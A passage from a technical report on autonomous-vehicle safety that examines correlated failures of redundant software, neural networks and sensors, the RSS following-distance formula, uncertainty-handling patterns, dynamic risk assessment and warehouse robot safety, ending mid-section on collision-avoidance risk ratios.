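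The researchers had suspected that people make the same mistakes on the hard parts of a problem even when they work separately. When they asked the students which parts had been most difficult, the answers were surprisingly similar. The experiment shows that keeping teams apart is not enough to justify multiplying their failure rates. However, it covered one problem and mostly inexperienced programmers, so it doesn't show how strongly professional teams' failures would be linked.

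Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had given a mathematical explanation in 1985. They imagined choosing a program at random from all those that teams might write for a specification. For each input x, the difficulty θ(x) is the probability that such a program fails on it. Two programs chosen separately both fail on x with probability θ(x)², so over all inputs:

P(both fail) = average of θ(x)² = (average of θ(x))² + variance of θ(x)

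A variance cannot be negative, so on average two such programs fail together at least as often as they would if their failures were independent. The two rates are equal only if every input is equally hard. Suppose half of all programs fail on each of the hardest 1% of inputs, and none fail on the rest. On average, one program fails on 0.5% of inputs, and two programs both fail on 0.25%. If their failures were independent, both would fail on only 0.0025%, which is 100 times less often.

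Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model in 1989 to teams that use different methods, so that what is hard for one team may be easy for another. A covariance between the two teams' difficulties replaces the variance, as in the fog formula. This covariance can be negative, in which case two deliberately different programs fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

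The shuttle could benefit in the same way. Suppose the planner relies on a camera and fails on 30% of demands in low sun, while the checker relies on lidar and fails on 30% of demands in fog. Each condition accounts for 3% of demands, the two never coincide, and each layer fails on 0.1% of its other demands. Both layers then fail together on about 0.002% of demands, a fifth of the rate expected if their failures were independent. But low sun and mist often occur together on autumn mornings. If a tenth of the foggy demands also have low sun, the joint failure rate rises to about 0.03%, three times the rate expected under independence. Sensors with different weaknesses can help a lot, but the benefit depends on how often their bad conditions coincide.

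Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that language models have made extra versions of a program easy to produce, and that people have begun to experiment with many versions again. Anyone who wants safety credit for these versions would have to measure how often they fail together.

### Networks that make the same mistakes

Designers can also train two neural networks separately and let one back up the other. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, measured how often such networks make mistakes on the same images. They used a correlation coefficient ρ, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if both networks fail on exactly the same images. For two networks with the same small failure probability p:

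P(both fail) ≈ ρp + p²

In the fog example, ρ is about 0.26. With p = 0.01, a correlation of even 0.01 doubles the rate of joint failures.

The group trained pairs of small networks to classify handwritten letters and small colour photographs. When both networks had the same training data, the correlation was 0.71 for letters and 0.73 to 0.74 for photographs. Training them on different data reduced it to about 0.58 for letters and 0.65 for photographs. Changing the network's architecture or its random starting values made almost no difference. This suggests that a supplier who trains two different networks on the same pictures gains little independence.

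The correlation was highest where the networks were most confident. On the one-eighth of images with the lowest combined uncertainty, it was 0.99 or higher in almost every test, so when one network made a confident mistake, the other nearly always made a mistake too. On the most uncertain one-eighth, it was between 0.23 and 0.45. Agreement between two confident networks is therefore weaker evidence that they are right than it seems.

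Adding more networks of the same kind didn't solve the problem. In a group of five networks trained on the letters, each was wrong on about 9% of images, and all five were wrong on the same image about 4% of the time. If their errors had been independent, all five would have been wrong on about six images in a million.

The researchers also tried to train networks to make different mistakes by penalising one network for repeating the other's wrong answer. A mild penalty lowered the correlation between two networks to about 0.5 and improved their combined accuracy by almost one percentage point, from 93.5%. A very strong penalty lowered the correlation to below 0.3 but reduced the networks' average accuracy from over 91% to about 72%.

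Different views of the same object worked better. The group showed five networks the same three-dimensional digits, with each network seeing them from a different angle, and the average correlation was only 0.24. All five still failed on about 3% of the digits, compared with about 0.1% if their errors had been independent.

The networks were small, and their error rates were far higher than a road vehicle could tolerate, at about 9% to 10% for the letters and 28% to 34% for the photographs. The correlations are therefore poor estimates for a pedestrian detector. Even so, training networks separately does not justify assuming that their errors are independent.

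This is a problem for designs that rely on independence to reduce testing, such as BMW's voting channels. By the group's most favourable estimate, it would take 1.5 trillion labelled images to show directly that perception causes far fewer deaths than human drivers do. Two independent channels would reduce that to 52 million, but a correlation of only 0.01 between the channels would raise it to about 37 billion.

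Engineers would need about as many images to show that the correlation is low enough as they would for the direct demonstration. According to Fraunhofer, the working group of carmakers and suppliers that favoured doer, checker and fallback is now studying how to argue that subsystems are sufficiently independent.

### Cameras, radar and lidar

Sensors that work on different physical principles are more likely to fail in different conditions. Radar, for example, is largely unaffected by poor light and works well in bad weather, but other radars can interfere with it.

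Possenti and colleagues group such faults by cause, which may be hardware, the environment, calibration, software, or a combination of these. This helps identify causes that different sensors share. Fog impairs both the camera and the lidar. Vibration and heat can shift several sensors out of alignment. If the sensors' clocks are out of sync, their measurements of a moving pedestrian will not match even when each sensor works perfectly.

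There seem to be few measurements of how often a camera, a radar and a lidar on the same vehicle all miss the same pedestrian. Possenti and colleagues report that earlier work has paid little attention to compound faults and has not catalogued how different kinds of fault interact when they occur together. They released software that can inject 94 kinds of simulated fault into recorded data (41 for cameras, 27 for lidar and 26 for radar). Researchers could use it to compare how detectors fail under the same disturbance. But the joint failure rate also depends on how often faults occur together on the road, which injecting simulated faults doesn't measure.

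Carmakers disagree about whether extra types of sensor are worthwhile. Tesla began dropping radar from its new cars in 2021 and relies on cameras. Supporters point out that people drive by sight, and that cameras are cheap and provide the most detail. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, argued in August 2025 that radar and lidar reduce safety because the software has to decide which sensor is right when they disagree. Designers of voting channels face the same problem when they decide how many sensors must agree before the vehicle brakes.

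*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) argues for several types of sensor but criticises the usual way of combining them, which is to merge camera, radar and lidar data into a single world model. In this design, the sensors have overlapping fields of view but are not independent. Mud on the camera or a large metal plate that interferes with the radar can corrupt the model, because it relies on all three. The alternative is to build separate subsystems, such as one that can drive with cameras and another that can drive with radar and lidar.

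The multi-sensor side has the better argument about fog, as long as at least one sensor that works in fog can trigger the brakes without going through the shared list. In October 2024, the American road safety regulator opened an investigation into Tesla's driving software after four crashes in which sun glare, fog or airborne dust had reduced visibility. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. These four crashes don't establish a failure rate or show that radar would have prevented them.

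A camera-only vehicle could still avoid much of the risk by slowing down or stopping when it can't see far enough. Recognising fog then becomes a safety function, and it has to work with images the fog has degraded.

### When better driving makes the monitor worse

Even a monitor with its own sensor and conventional software can depend on the system it watches. *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) showed this in a driving simulator. A neural network drove the car, and a separate program used lidar data, which the network did not have, to trigger emergency braking. The researchers tested versions of the network saved at five stages of training, each on 2,400 trips. They first let the car drive without the monitor until it crashed or arrived, then replayed the same trips with the monitor, enabling its brakes two seconds before each original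 crash.

As training made the network safer, the monitor became less effective, even though the monitor itself had not changed. In normal traffic, it failed to prevent 24% of crashes at the second stage and 43% at the fifth. The network had learned to handle many of the situations that the monitor could also handle, so a larger share of the remaining situations were too difficult for both.

With twice as many vehicles on the road, the network improved between the second and fifth stages, but the car as a whole became more dangerous. Crashes per kilometre fell 26% without the monitor, from 0.69 to 0.51, but rose 18% with it, from 0.173 to 0.204. An analyst who had reused the monitor's earlier success rate would have predicted an average of 0.107 crashes per kilometre over all traffic levels, but the actual average was 0.174.

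A car that crashes this often is nothing like a commercial product, and the researchers present the result only as proof that the effect can occur. But the result undermines the convenient practice of assessing the checker once and keeping its PFD through every update of the nominal channel. The PFD depends on which failures the nominal channel leaves to the checker, so engineers have to measure it again after each update.

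Monitors can also complement each other. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) tested three kinds on software that guides an aircraft's landing by camera. One checks whether conditions are within the operational design domain, another looks for images unlike the training data, and a third looks for cases where the model is likely to be wrong. The paper measured their "safety gain", a metric from *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) for how much safer a system is with a monitor than without one. The gain from all three together was almost the sum of their separate gains, so they mostly caught different errors. Together, they also rejected more outputs, so the landing system was available less often.

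Fenn and colleagues describe a design in which an independent channel with its own sensors checks for conditions known to degrade the main perception, such as poor visibility. They also cite a rival proposal, called model-centred assurance, in which the monitor uses the same inputs as the main system. Its proponents argue that the main perception will always be better equipped than any monitor. This may be true in clear weather, but in fog a poorer sensor that still works would help the shuttle more than checking the same foggy image again.

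### Carrying uncertainty through the architecture

A Bayesian network can represent these dependencies directly, using arrows for influences and tables of conditional probabilities. If fog has arrows to both the camera and the lidar, the calculation accounts for their shared weakness.

In *Towards Using Probabilistic Models to Design Software Systems with Inherent Uncertainty*, Serban, Poll and Visser (2020) used this method to compare two perception systems. Both detect objects, estimate distances and assign every pixel to a category such as road or pedestrian. One system uses a single encoder, the part of the network that extracts features from the image, for all three tasks, while the other uses a separate encoder for each. The researchers classed each task's uncertainty as low or high and took the probabilities from tests on a collection of city street scenes.

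In the shared system, a single gap in the encoder's knowledge can affect all three tasks. The encoder's uncertainty was high in 18% of cases, and in those cases the object detector's uncertainty was high at least 61% of the time, even without noise in the scene. When there was strong noise in the distance estimate, high uncertainty at the planner was about 10% less likely with the separate system than with the shared one.

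The result reversed when uncertainty became very high throughout, probably because three separate networks have three chances to be uncertain, whereas a shared encoder has one. Dependence is harmful between backups, where the danger is that all of them fail, but it can help between components that all have to be right, because errors on the same images leave more images error-free. In the fog example, the chance that at least one of the two layers fails is 1.7%, compared with 2.0% for independent layers.

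The method's results are only as accurate as its probability tables, and Serban and colleagues assume that their street scenes do not cover all driving situations. Bayesian networks also cannot contain loops, which are common in real perception systems, for example when the tracker's results help determine where the detector searches in the next image.

Groß and colleagues, whose definition of uncertainty the wrapper uses, face the same issue while the vehicle is running. If a decision depends on several uncertain values, they suggest giving each value a fixed share of the total acceptable uncertainty. With two values and a total limit of one in a million, each could be allowed one in two million. The sum of the shares is a valid limit on the chance that either value is wrong, however the errors are related. But fixed shares can be stricter than necessary, because one value may exceed its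 share while another is below its own. Combining the uncertainties first would avoid this. Groß and colleagues name the dependence between the uncertainties of different components as an open issue, and their own simulation had only one uncertain value.

Adding the uncertainties of two layers that back each other up does not help, because the designer wants to know the probability that both are wrong. Estimates made during operation partly account for the errors the layers share. If the planner and the checker each report an uncertainty of 30% in fog and 0.1% in clear air, the estimates already reflect their shared weakness in fog. Multiplying them gives 9% in fog, which is correct if nothing else links their errors. If something does, such as fog density that neither estimate takes into account, the true figure could be as high as 30%. Engineers cannot safely claim a figure below 30% until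 they have measured how often both layers miss the same person in fog.

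## How behaviour is adapted to uncertainty and risk

A system that estimates its uncertainty can act on it, for example by driving more slowly, keeping a longer gap or replacing a doubtful estimate with a safer value. The gap between two vehicles is the easiest case to calculate, because one formula gives the distance the rear vehicle must keep.

### The RSS distance formula

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules that turn the legal duty of care into formulas. They worked at Mobileye, a supplier of driving software. A vehicle that obeys RSS can still be in an accident, because others may drive into it, but it should never cause one. One rule requires it to stay far enough behind the vehicle in front to stop in time if that vehicle brakes abruptly. The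 minimum distance is:

d = v₂ρ + ½aρ² + (v₂ + aρ)² / (2b₂) − v₁² / (2b₁)

If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero. The last column gives values for two vans travelling at the same speed.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| v₁, v₂ | Speeds of the front and rear vehicles | 19.4 m/s (70 km/h) |
| ρ | Response time before the rear vehicle brakes | 0.1 s |
| a | Highest acceleration of the rear vehicle during the response time | 2 m/s² |
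| b₂ | Braking that the rear vehicle is sure to achieve | 6.4 m/s² |
| b₁ | Hardest braking that the front vehicle could achieve | 7.8 or 10.8 m/s² |

The first three terms add up to the rear van's stopping distance, here 32.1 metres. The last term is the front van's braking distance. If tyre grip limits its braking, b₁ = μg, where g is 9.81 m/s² and μ is the coefficient of friction between tyres and road.

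On dry asphalt the friction coefficient μ is about 0.8, so the front van needs 24.1 metres to stop and the rear van has to keep a gap of 8.0 metres. A designer who cannot measure μ has to assume the highest value that could occur under the front van, say 1.1, because the rear van needs the largest gap when the front van stops in the shortest distance. With μ at 1.1, the front van stops in 17.5 metres and the required gap grows to 14.6 metres.

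Even this worst case is hard to determine. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, note that the friction coefficient μ can exceed 1 for some materials and that owners fit better brakes and tyres. The rear vehicle may also brake less well than its designers expected, because of worn brakes, a downhill slope or a bend where the tyres need some of their grip to steer. According to *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, a vehicle that allowed for the strongest braking of any vehicle in the world would keep extremely long following distances.

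Koopman and colleagues also found an omission in the formula itself. It compares only where the two vehicles stop, but they can collide before then. Suppose both travel at 20 metres per second. The front one brakes at 4 m/s², and the rear one holds its speed for one second, then brakes at 8 m/s². The rear vehicle needs 45 metres to stop and the front one 50, so the formula allows a gap of zero. But two seconds after the front vehicle starts to brake, the rear one has gained four metres on it, so they collide if the initial gap is less than four metres. The group added a term to the formula for such cases.

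RSS covers driving decisions and takes the measured positions and speeds as given. To handle sensing errors, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues rely on at least two independent subsystems that can each detect any object. They calculate that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would then be enough to support a target of one death in a billion hours. Like the testing of BMW's voting channels, this calculation depends on the subsystems failing independently.

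### Proof within small regions

A gap that is safe on an icy hill is far longer than necessary on a flat, dry road. Koopman and colleagues therefore want to divide the ODD into small regions, which they call micro-ODDs, and prove the safe distance separately for each. A region might cover flat, dry roads at up to 80 kilometres per hour, with strict limits on every value in the formula. The vehicle would change its behaviour when it moves from one region to another.

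They keep probability distributions out of the formula because these would weaken the proof. They also object to "worst" values that hold only most of the time, since such values hide the uncertainty without removing it. In their scheme, all the uncertainty lies in whether the vehicle has selected the right region. That is easier to examine, but if the vehicle mistakes ice for a wet road, the proof, though correct, will not apply to the road it is on.

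Groß and colleagues estimate the front vehicle's friction with a learned model and accept a small, stated probability that the estimate is too low, an approach Koopman's group avoids.

### Four patterns for handling an uncertain value

The four patterns of Groß and colleagues are small components that designers can place between the friction estimate and the distance formula. They differ in whether the estimate is a single value with its uncertainty or a curve that gives the uncertainty of every possible value, and in whether the acceptable uncertainty is fixed or depends on the situation.

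An uncertainty supervisor compares the uncertainty of a single value with a fixed threshold. If the uncertainty exceeds the threshold, the supervisor replaces the value with the worst case. An adaptive uncertainty supervisor adjusts the threshold to the situation, for example when a driver is watching the road.

A safety margin selector takes the whole curve as input. Higher friction values are less likely to be too low, so the selector can move up the curve until the uncertainty is acceptable and use that value. An adaptive safety margin selector combines the curve with a threshold that depends on the situation.

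Suppose the friction under the front van is most likely 0.8, with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of 0.03. The acceptable uncertainty is one in a million, or one in 100,000 while a driver supervises. The patterns with a fixed threshold always use one in a million. The supervisors need a single value, so the friction component adds a fixed margin and reports 0.93. There is about a seven in a million chance that the true friction is higher.

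| Pattern | Friction and gap without a supervising driver | Friction and gap with a supervising driver |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty supervisor | 1.10, 14.6 m | 1.10, 14.6 m |
| Adaptive uncertainty supervisor | 1.10, 14.6 m | 0.93, 11.4 m |
| Safety margin selector | 0.94, 11.7 m | 0.94, 11.7 m |
| Adaptive safety margin selector | 0.94, 11.7 m | 0.93, 11.3 m |

The supervisor discards a fairly good estimate because it narrowly misses the threshold, while the selector only adds a little more margin. In this example, adapting the threshold makes a large difference to a supervisor but hardly any to a selector. Designers also cannot vary the threshold freely, because ISO 26262 forbids dividing driving situations so finely that the required safety integrity level drops inappropriately.

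### The platooning simulation

Groß and colleagues tested the patterns in a simulation of platooning, in which lorries follow each other closely under automatic control. Both vehicles travelled at the same speed, between 60 and 80 kilometres per hour. A driver supervised half of the time. The acceptable uncertainty was 0.00001 with supervision and 0.000001 without it.

The simulated friction ranged from 0.8 on dry asphalt to 0.14 on ice or standing water. The weather consisted of 300 dry days, 100 with light rain, 60 with snow and 5 with heavy or freezing rain. These add up to 465, so they can only be relative weights. The estimation errors followed a normal distribution, cut off at friction values of 0.1 and 1.1, with a standard deviation ranging from 0.02 in the best conditions to 0.075 in the worst. The simulation treated every other value in the distance formula as exact or set it to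 its worst case.

| How the front vehicle's friction was set | Average gap, 0.1 s response time | Average gap, 0.8 s response time |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 14.67 m | 33.35 m |
| Learned estimate, same uncertainty in all situations | 13.73 m | 32.41 m |
| Uncertainty supervisor | 12.65 m | 31.33 m |
| Adaptive uncertainty supervisor | 12.31 m | 30.99 m |
| Safety margin selector | 10.64 m | 29.32 m |
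| Adaptive safety margin selector | 10.36 m | 29.04 m |

The best pattern shortens the gap by 4.3 metres at both response times, because the front vehicle's friction affects only the last term of the formula. The reduction is 29% of the gap for a response time of 0.1 seconds but 13% for 0.8 seconds, which is closer to a human response time. Most of the benefit comes from using the whole curve, and adapting the threshold saves only about 0.3 metres more.

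The group suggests that road capacity could rise by roughly the same percentage as the gap shrinks, but this ignores the length of the vehicles. If lorries are 16.5 metres long, a 13% shorter gap makes room for about 9% more of them.

The assumed error distribution matters more than any of this. On a normal curve, a probability of one in a million lies almost five standard deviations from the mean, where real data are very scarce. If a model badly misestimates friction on one road in 10,000, a margin taken from the normal curve will not meet the one-in-a-million threshold. To show with 95% confidence that a value is too low at most once in a million cases, engineers would need about three million independent measurements without such an error. The lowest uncertainty that the time-series-aware wrapper could justify for traffic signs was 0.72%, 7,200 times as high as one in a million.

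The simulation also shows that a poor model may bring no benefit. With a true friction of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.1, none of the patterns improved on the worst case.

A shorter gap can be dangerous in situations that the formula leaves out. *Ensuring Safe Autonomy* (Wolf, 2024) describes a vehicle following another at the RSS distance towards a lorry that has broken down in their lane. The vehicle in front changes lanes at the last moment, leaving the one behind facing a stationary obstacle. In the example of the two vans, the rear van needs 32.1 metres to stop. If the front van is six metres long, the rear van has about 21 metres with the worst-case gap and hits the lorry at 44 kilometres per hour. With the 8-metre gap, it has 14 metres and hits the lorry at 55 kilometres per hour. The longer gap, which results from a pessimistic friction value, therefore also lowers the impact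 speed in a collision that has nothing to do with friction being low.

### Uncertainty budgets

Dividing the acceptable uncertainty into fixed shares can make the following distance longer than necessary when the formula has several uncertain inputs. Suppose the total is one in a million, with half for the front van's friction and half for the rear van's brakes. On a given stretch of road, the uncertainty is 0.8 in a million for friction and 0.1 in a million for the brakes. The sum of 0.9 in a million is acceptable, but friction exceeds its share, so a supervisor replaces it with the worst case even though the brakes use much less than theirs.

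Safety margin selectors also waste margin by adding together separate margins for independent errors, which are rarely both extreme at the same moment. For example, if the friction margin adds three metres to the gap and the brake margin adds four, the total is seven metres. If the errors are normally distributed and the designer combines them before choosing a margin, just under five metres is enough for the same total uncertainty.

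For this, the component that calculates the distance has to accept a distribution for every input and produce a distribution of safe distances. One pattern can then select a distance from the result. The designer also has to know how the errors are related. If the friction and brake errors always reached their extremes together, the combined margin would be almost seven metres again, and a designer who assumed the errors were independent would leave the vans two metres too close.

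### Capability: which guarantees hold now

Dynamic risk management extends the same idea from one value to the behaviour of the whole system. Weiss and Trapp (2019), in *Towards Dynamic Safety Management for Autonomous Systems*, argued that strict worst-case assumptions would make autonomous systems impossible to develop at reasonable cost. In the version Schneider and colleagues describe in their 2024 overview, software assesses what the system can currently do safely and how risky the current situation is, then adjusts the behaviour to both. For instance, it could change the values in the RSS formula that designers otherwise fix in advance.

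Conditional safety certificates, or ConSerts, are one way to assess capability. Unlike an ordinary certificate, which states that a product is safe under fixed conditions, a ConSert contains several possible guarantees, each with the conditions under which it holds. The machines check those conditions themselves when they connect, but safety experts or authorised bodies still examine the argument behind every guarantee beforehand.

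*WAP* (Schneider, Trapp and colleagues, 2021) explains the method with a tractor and a baler, a machine that gathers cut hay into bales. The baler controls the tractor's speed and steering, drives it along the row of hay, and stops it when a bale is complete. Tractors, balers and sensors come from many manufacturers, and nobody can test every combination. Products on the market therefore worked only for particular pairs that the manufacturers had analysed together.

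One hazard is that the tractor starts to move by itself while it should be standing still. Near houses people are often close to the machine, so the function that prevents this needs the agricultural performance level d. In remote fields the less demanding level c is sufficient. The baler's manufacturer can offer three guarantees:

- All automatic functions are available everywhere, if the tractor guarantees level d.
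- All automatic functions are available only in certain areas, if the tractor guarantees level c and the machine is in such an area.
- Without any further conditions, only limited operation is available, for example without automatic steering or starting from standstill.

When the farmer connects the machines, those that don't depend on others, such as the sensors, check their own conditions first and report their guarantees. The baler checks these against its demands and selects the best guarantee whose conditions hold. Since every condition is either true or false, engineers can verify the logic with ordinary methods. It may be harder to establish whether a condition holds. For example, the machine needs a GPS position and a map to tell a remote field from one beside a playground. Schneider and colleagues point out that this mechanism would also have to be safe, which they assume in their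 example.

ConSerts cannot express that a condition is probably true. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, use a Bayesian network to express such probabilities for a self-parking car. They derive the relevant conditions, such as fog, rain and the angle of the sun, from a fault tree. During operation, the network combines measurements of these conditions with the quality of the training data and the model to calculate how likely the object detector is to work correctly and how uncertain that estimate is.

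They also used an algorithm to refine the limits of the ODD from simulated drives, and one of the learned rules looks wrong. At speeds above about 57 kilometres per hour in heavy rain, it permits operation when visibility is below 2,615 metres but not when visibility is better. This reading assumes that the fog value in the rule means visibility in metres, as their list of conditions indicates. Engineers would have to check such rules against common sense before using them to relax any limits.

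### Risk: what could happen next

Situation-Aware Dynamic Risk Assessment (SINADRA), a framework from Fraunhofer IESE, estimates how likely a planned behaviour is to end in an accident. It uses Bayesian networks whose inputs include road layout, light, weather, traffic rules and how road users react to each other. Formulas like RSS leave out most of these inputs.

The shuttle could use such a network when a pedestrian is standing at the kerb. Suppose pedestrians step out on 1% of approaches normally, but on 20% when a bus has just stopped across the road. If the shuttle's perception gives a probability of 30% that the vehicle opposite is a stopping bus, the network calculates:

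0.3 × 0.20 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.067

The shuttle can slow down when the risk is 6.7% and maintain its speed when the risk is 1%. The calculation accounts for uncertain perception only if the 30% probability is realistic. If the software assigns zero probability to a bus that is there, the estimated risk drops to 1%, a twentieth of the true risk.

*ReSonAte*, a framework by Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ReSonAte*, uses bow-tie diagrams instead. The middle of the diagram is the moment when control is lost, such as a car approaching an obstacle too fast. The threats that can lead to it are on the left, the possible consequences are on the right, and the protection layers lie in between. For a state s of the car and its surroundings:

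collision rate(s) = threat rate(s) × PFD₁(s) × PFD₂(s)

This is the LOPA formula with PFDs that change during the drive. It still requires the layers to fail independently within each state. But if the state is known, it avoids the error of multiplying PFDs that have been averaged over good and bad weather.

The group tested this on a simulated car, which a neural network steered and slowed using camera images, with a radar-based emergency brake as backup. They ran 300 simulated scenes with varying weather and camera faults to estimate how often the network failed to slow down for another vehicle. They then compared the predicted collision rates with the results of 608 test runs.

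Predicted and actual collisions rose together, although ReSonAte predicted too many when its estimate exceeded one collision a minute. The log-likelihood, which measures how well predictions fit the outcomes, was −709.8 with the changing estimate and −740.7 with one fixed collision rate. The difference of 30.9 is very strong evidence that the changing estimate fits better. Over 608 runs, it makes the outcome of an average run about 5% more probable, which is a modest improvement. This was a strict test of the changing estimate, because the researchers calculated the fixed rate from the number of collisions in the same runs.

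The simulated car averaged 0.83 collisions a minute, so the results are weak evidence about a vehicle that should have almost none. The group admits that ordinary sampling would miss the rare combinations of conditions that cause accidents in a mature product. The risk calculation took 0.3 milliseconds, but the monitors that supplied its inputs lengthened each processing cycle from 24 to 217 milliseconds. At 30 kilometres per hour, the shuttle travels 1.6 metres in the extra time.

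A second, preliminary test used a simulated underwater vehicle. When one of its thrusters dropped to 60% efficiency, the estimated likelihood of a collision rose to 0.25. After the vehicle redistributed the work among its thrusters, the estimate fell to 0.15.

### Control: what the system changes

Hartsell and colleagues suggest simple responses when the estimated risk exceeds a limit. The car stops, or the underwater vehicle surfaces. Dynamic risk management also allows gentler responses. The shuttle can lower its speed, move away from the kerb or lengthen its gap. It can also keep driving with a failed sensor if the road is empty and the failure poses little risk there.

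Designers have to avoid counting the same uncertainty twice. If fog makes perception uncertain, the shuttle may rate its detector as weaker in the capability assessment and the road as more dangerous in the risk assessment, then reduce its speed for both reasons. Schneider and colleagues acknowledge this overlap and say designers must separate the two assessments carefully.

### When the risk estimate itself is wrong

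A system that relies on perception to estimate risk can relax a safety margin when its perception is wrong. Wolf, of Fraunhofer IESE, calls this dependence an open challenge for dynamic risk management.

Suppose an autonomous shuttle passes a crossing at 15 kilometres per hour when it detects someone near the kerb and at 30 when it doesn't. In fog, its detector misses 30% of the people there, so the shuttle passes them at 30 kilometres per hour. A fixed limit of 15 kilometres per hour would protect these people too.

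The higher speed also makes the emergency brake less effective. Once the brakes respond, the shuttle can stop within 1.2 metres from 15 kilometres per hour, but from 30 it cannot stop before reaching a pedestrian who steps out three metres ahead. One missed detection has therefore removed the protection of the lower speed and weakened the brake, even though the brake has its own radar.

One answer is to let the system adapt only within fixed limits that apply whatever it perceives. For example, a limit of 20 kilometres per hour at every crossing would let the shuttle stop within three metres if the brakes respond within 0.17 seconds. It would also add three seconds to every 50-metre stretch that the shuttle could have driven at 30. Stricter limits leave less to gain from adapting.

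*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) describes a framework in which engineers certify a learned component's maximum failure rate for a range of conditions. A monitor triggers a minimal risk manoeuvre when conditions leave that range, for instance in extreme weather, but it can only do this if it recognises the weather. Evidence for the certificate is also difficult to obtain. The framework uses Hoeffding's inequality, a general statistical bound, to calculate how many samples the engineers need. For a failure rate of one in a billion at 99% confidence, applying the inequality directly gives about 2 × 10¹⁸ samples. An exact calculation for a test with no failures gives 4.6 billion, which is still far beyond ordinary road testing.

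A system with conservative defaults starts from the worst case and relaxes a margin only when it has evidence that this is safe. The supervisors described by Groß and colleagues work this way, and so does the baler's third guarantee, which is unconditional. Conservative defaults help when information is missing or the system reports high uncertainty, but not when the system is confidently wrong. Gottschalk and colleagues found that two networks share almost all of their most confident errors, so checking against a second network may not reveal the problem.

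Requiring better evidence before a shuttle speeds up can strengthen its default of driving slowly. A lidar measurement that reaches the ground across the whole crossing is much better evidence of an empty road than an empty object list, which does not show that nothing is there. If fog absorbs the laser light, the measurement is missing and the shuttle stays slow.

Schneider and colleagues rely most on Fraunhofer IESE's separate, conventional last layer, because they accept that parts of dynamic risk management may use learned models that nobody can assure to the highest level. Engineers must therefore design the last layer for the highest speed and the shortest gap that the adaptive layers can choose. The shuttle's brake does not meet this requirement at 30 kilometres per hour.

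The last layer of protection cannot make up for a gap that is already too short. If the friction estimate for the front van is wrong, the error becomes apparent only when that van brakes harder than expected, and by then even a perfect emergency brake may be too late. The last layer would have to enforce its own minimum gap, and without a trustworthy friction value, that gap would have to be based on the worst case. The 4.3 metres saved in the simulation therefore depend on trusting the friction estimate.

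Hard braking is sometimes unsafe. In Wolf's example, an off-road vehicle climbing a slope brakes for an obstacle it has just detected, loses its grip, starts to slide and may roll over. Hitting the obstacle could have been less dangerous. A last layer that follows one simple rule cannot weigh these risks against each other, which is the main reason for wanting situation-dependent risk assessment.

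### The warehouse work with Hitachi

Warehouses are a better place to try this because vehicles are slow, the operator controls the building, and sensors on the walls can detect what a robot cannot. Conventional safety concepts still slow work down a lot. Reich, Gerber and colleagues (2022) explain in *Engineering Dynamic Risk and Capability Models to Improve Cooperation Efficiency* that these concepts either separate robots from people completely or stop a robot whenever its path crosses a worst-case danger area around a worker.

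Fraunhofer IESE and Hitachi combined ConSerts and SINADRA to replace those fixed areas. According to Fraunhofer, the system can use a worker's current task, or earlier movements at the same spot, to estimate where the worker is likely to walk. A robot then brakes less often for someone who is unlikely to cross its path. Fraunhofer IESE predicts a 20% reduction in the robots' movement time when people and robots move in similar directions. Fraunhofer IESE states in a separate account that this figure comes from a simulation, and it doesn't cover people who cross a robot's path.

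A second project with Hitachi dealt with automated forklifts at blind corners, where drivers, workers and machines can detect each other only when they enter the junction. Fraunhofer IKS's *How robots in warehouses operate safely and efficiently* describes sensors in the building that act like a traffic light: they let a forklift cross quickly if nobody is near and otherwise signal it to slow down or stop. In simulation, forklifts that could benefit from the sensors crossed in about 30% less time, and there were no collisions.

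The virtual workers followed fixed paths and either gave way to forklifts or ignored them, so the simulation did not test people who hesitate or turn back. Fraunhofer IKS also warns that relying on outside sensors creates new hazards. If a sensor misses a worker, a forklift that would have slowed down at the corner will cross it at speed.

Hitachi has described a system in which each machine must stay inside an exclusive area, which the system updates from sensor data. A separate, remote safety mechanism sends a stop command if the machine leaves its area because of a malfunction, or if a person seems about to enter. This protects people well when a machine leaves its area, but less well when the sensors have missed a worker, unless the remote mechanism uses different sensors from those that set the area.

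Neither Fraunhofer nor Hitachi seems to have published measurements from a working warehouse since Adler's favourable account of the approach in August 2023. Useful measurements would include both journey times and remote stops per hour. If forklifts became faster but needed more emergency stops, the adaptive layers would be saving time by relying more on the last layer.

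## How protection layers interfere with one another

An emergency stop can itself cause an accident. If the shuttle brakes hard for a radar ghost, a cyclist close behind may ride into it, even though no part of the brake has broken. Two layers can also give conflicting commands, and engineers sometimes switch off one layer because it disturbs another. People also pay less attention when they trust a machine to protect them. A layer's PFD doesn't include any of these effects, because it is only the probability that the layer fails when it is needed.

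### Conflicting commands

Suppose a pedestrian steps out in front of a shuttle and the planner starts to steer around her. A moment later, the emergency braking system detects her too and brakes as hard as it can. Braking and steering share the tyres' limited grip. If the tyres can provide a total acceleration of 7.5 metres per second squared and the turn needs 4, √(7.5² − 4²) = 6.3 remains for braking. If braking uses the full 7.5, no grip is left for steering and the shuttle carries straight on, even though either manoeuvre might have worked by itself.

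Two aircraft collided in this way over Überlingen in southern Germany in July 2002, and 71 people died. An air traffic controller told the crew of a Tupolev to descend. Seconds later, the Tupolev's collision-avoidance computer issued an instruction to climb, while the computer in the other aircraft, a Boeing, issued one to descend. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed their computer, so both aircraft descended. The computers had coordinated their instructions, but the controller did not know what those instructions were. Aviation authorities later made it explicit that crews must follow the computer if it contradicts the controller. A shuttle needs a similar rule, built into whatever component passes commands to the brakes and steering.

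### Counting the collisions a layer causes

Aviation engineers judge a collision-avoidance system by its risk ratio:

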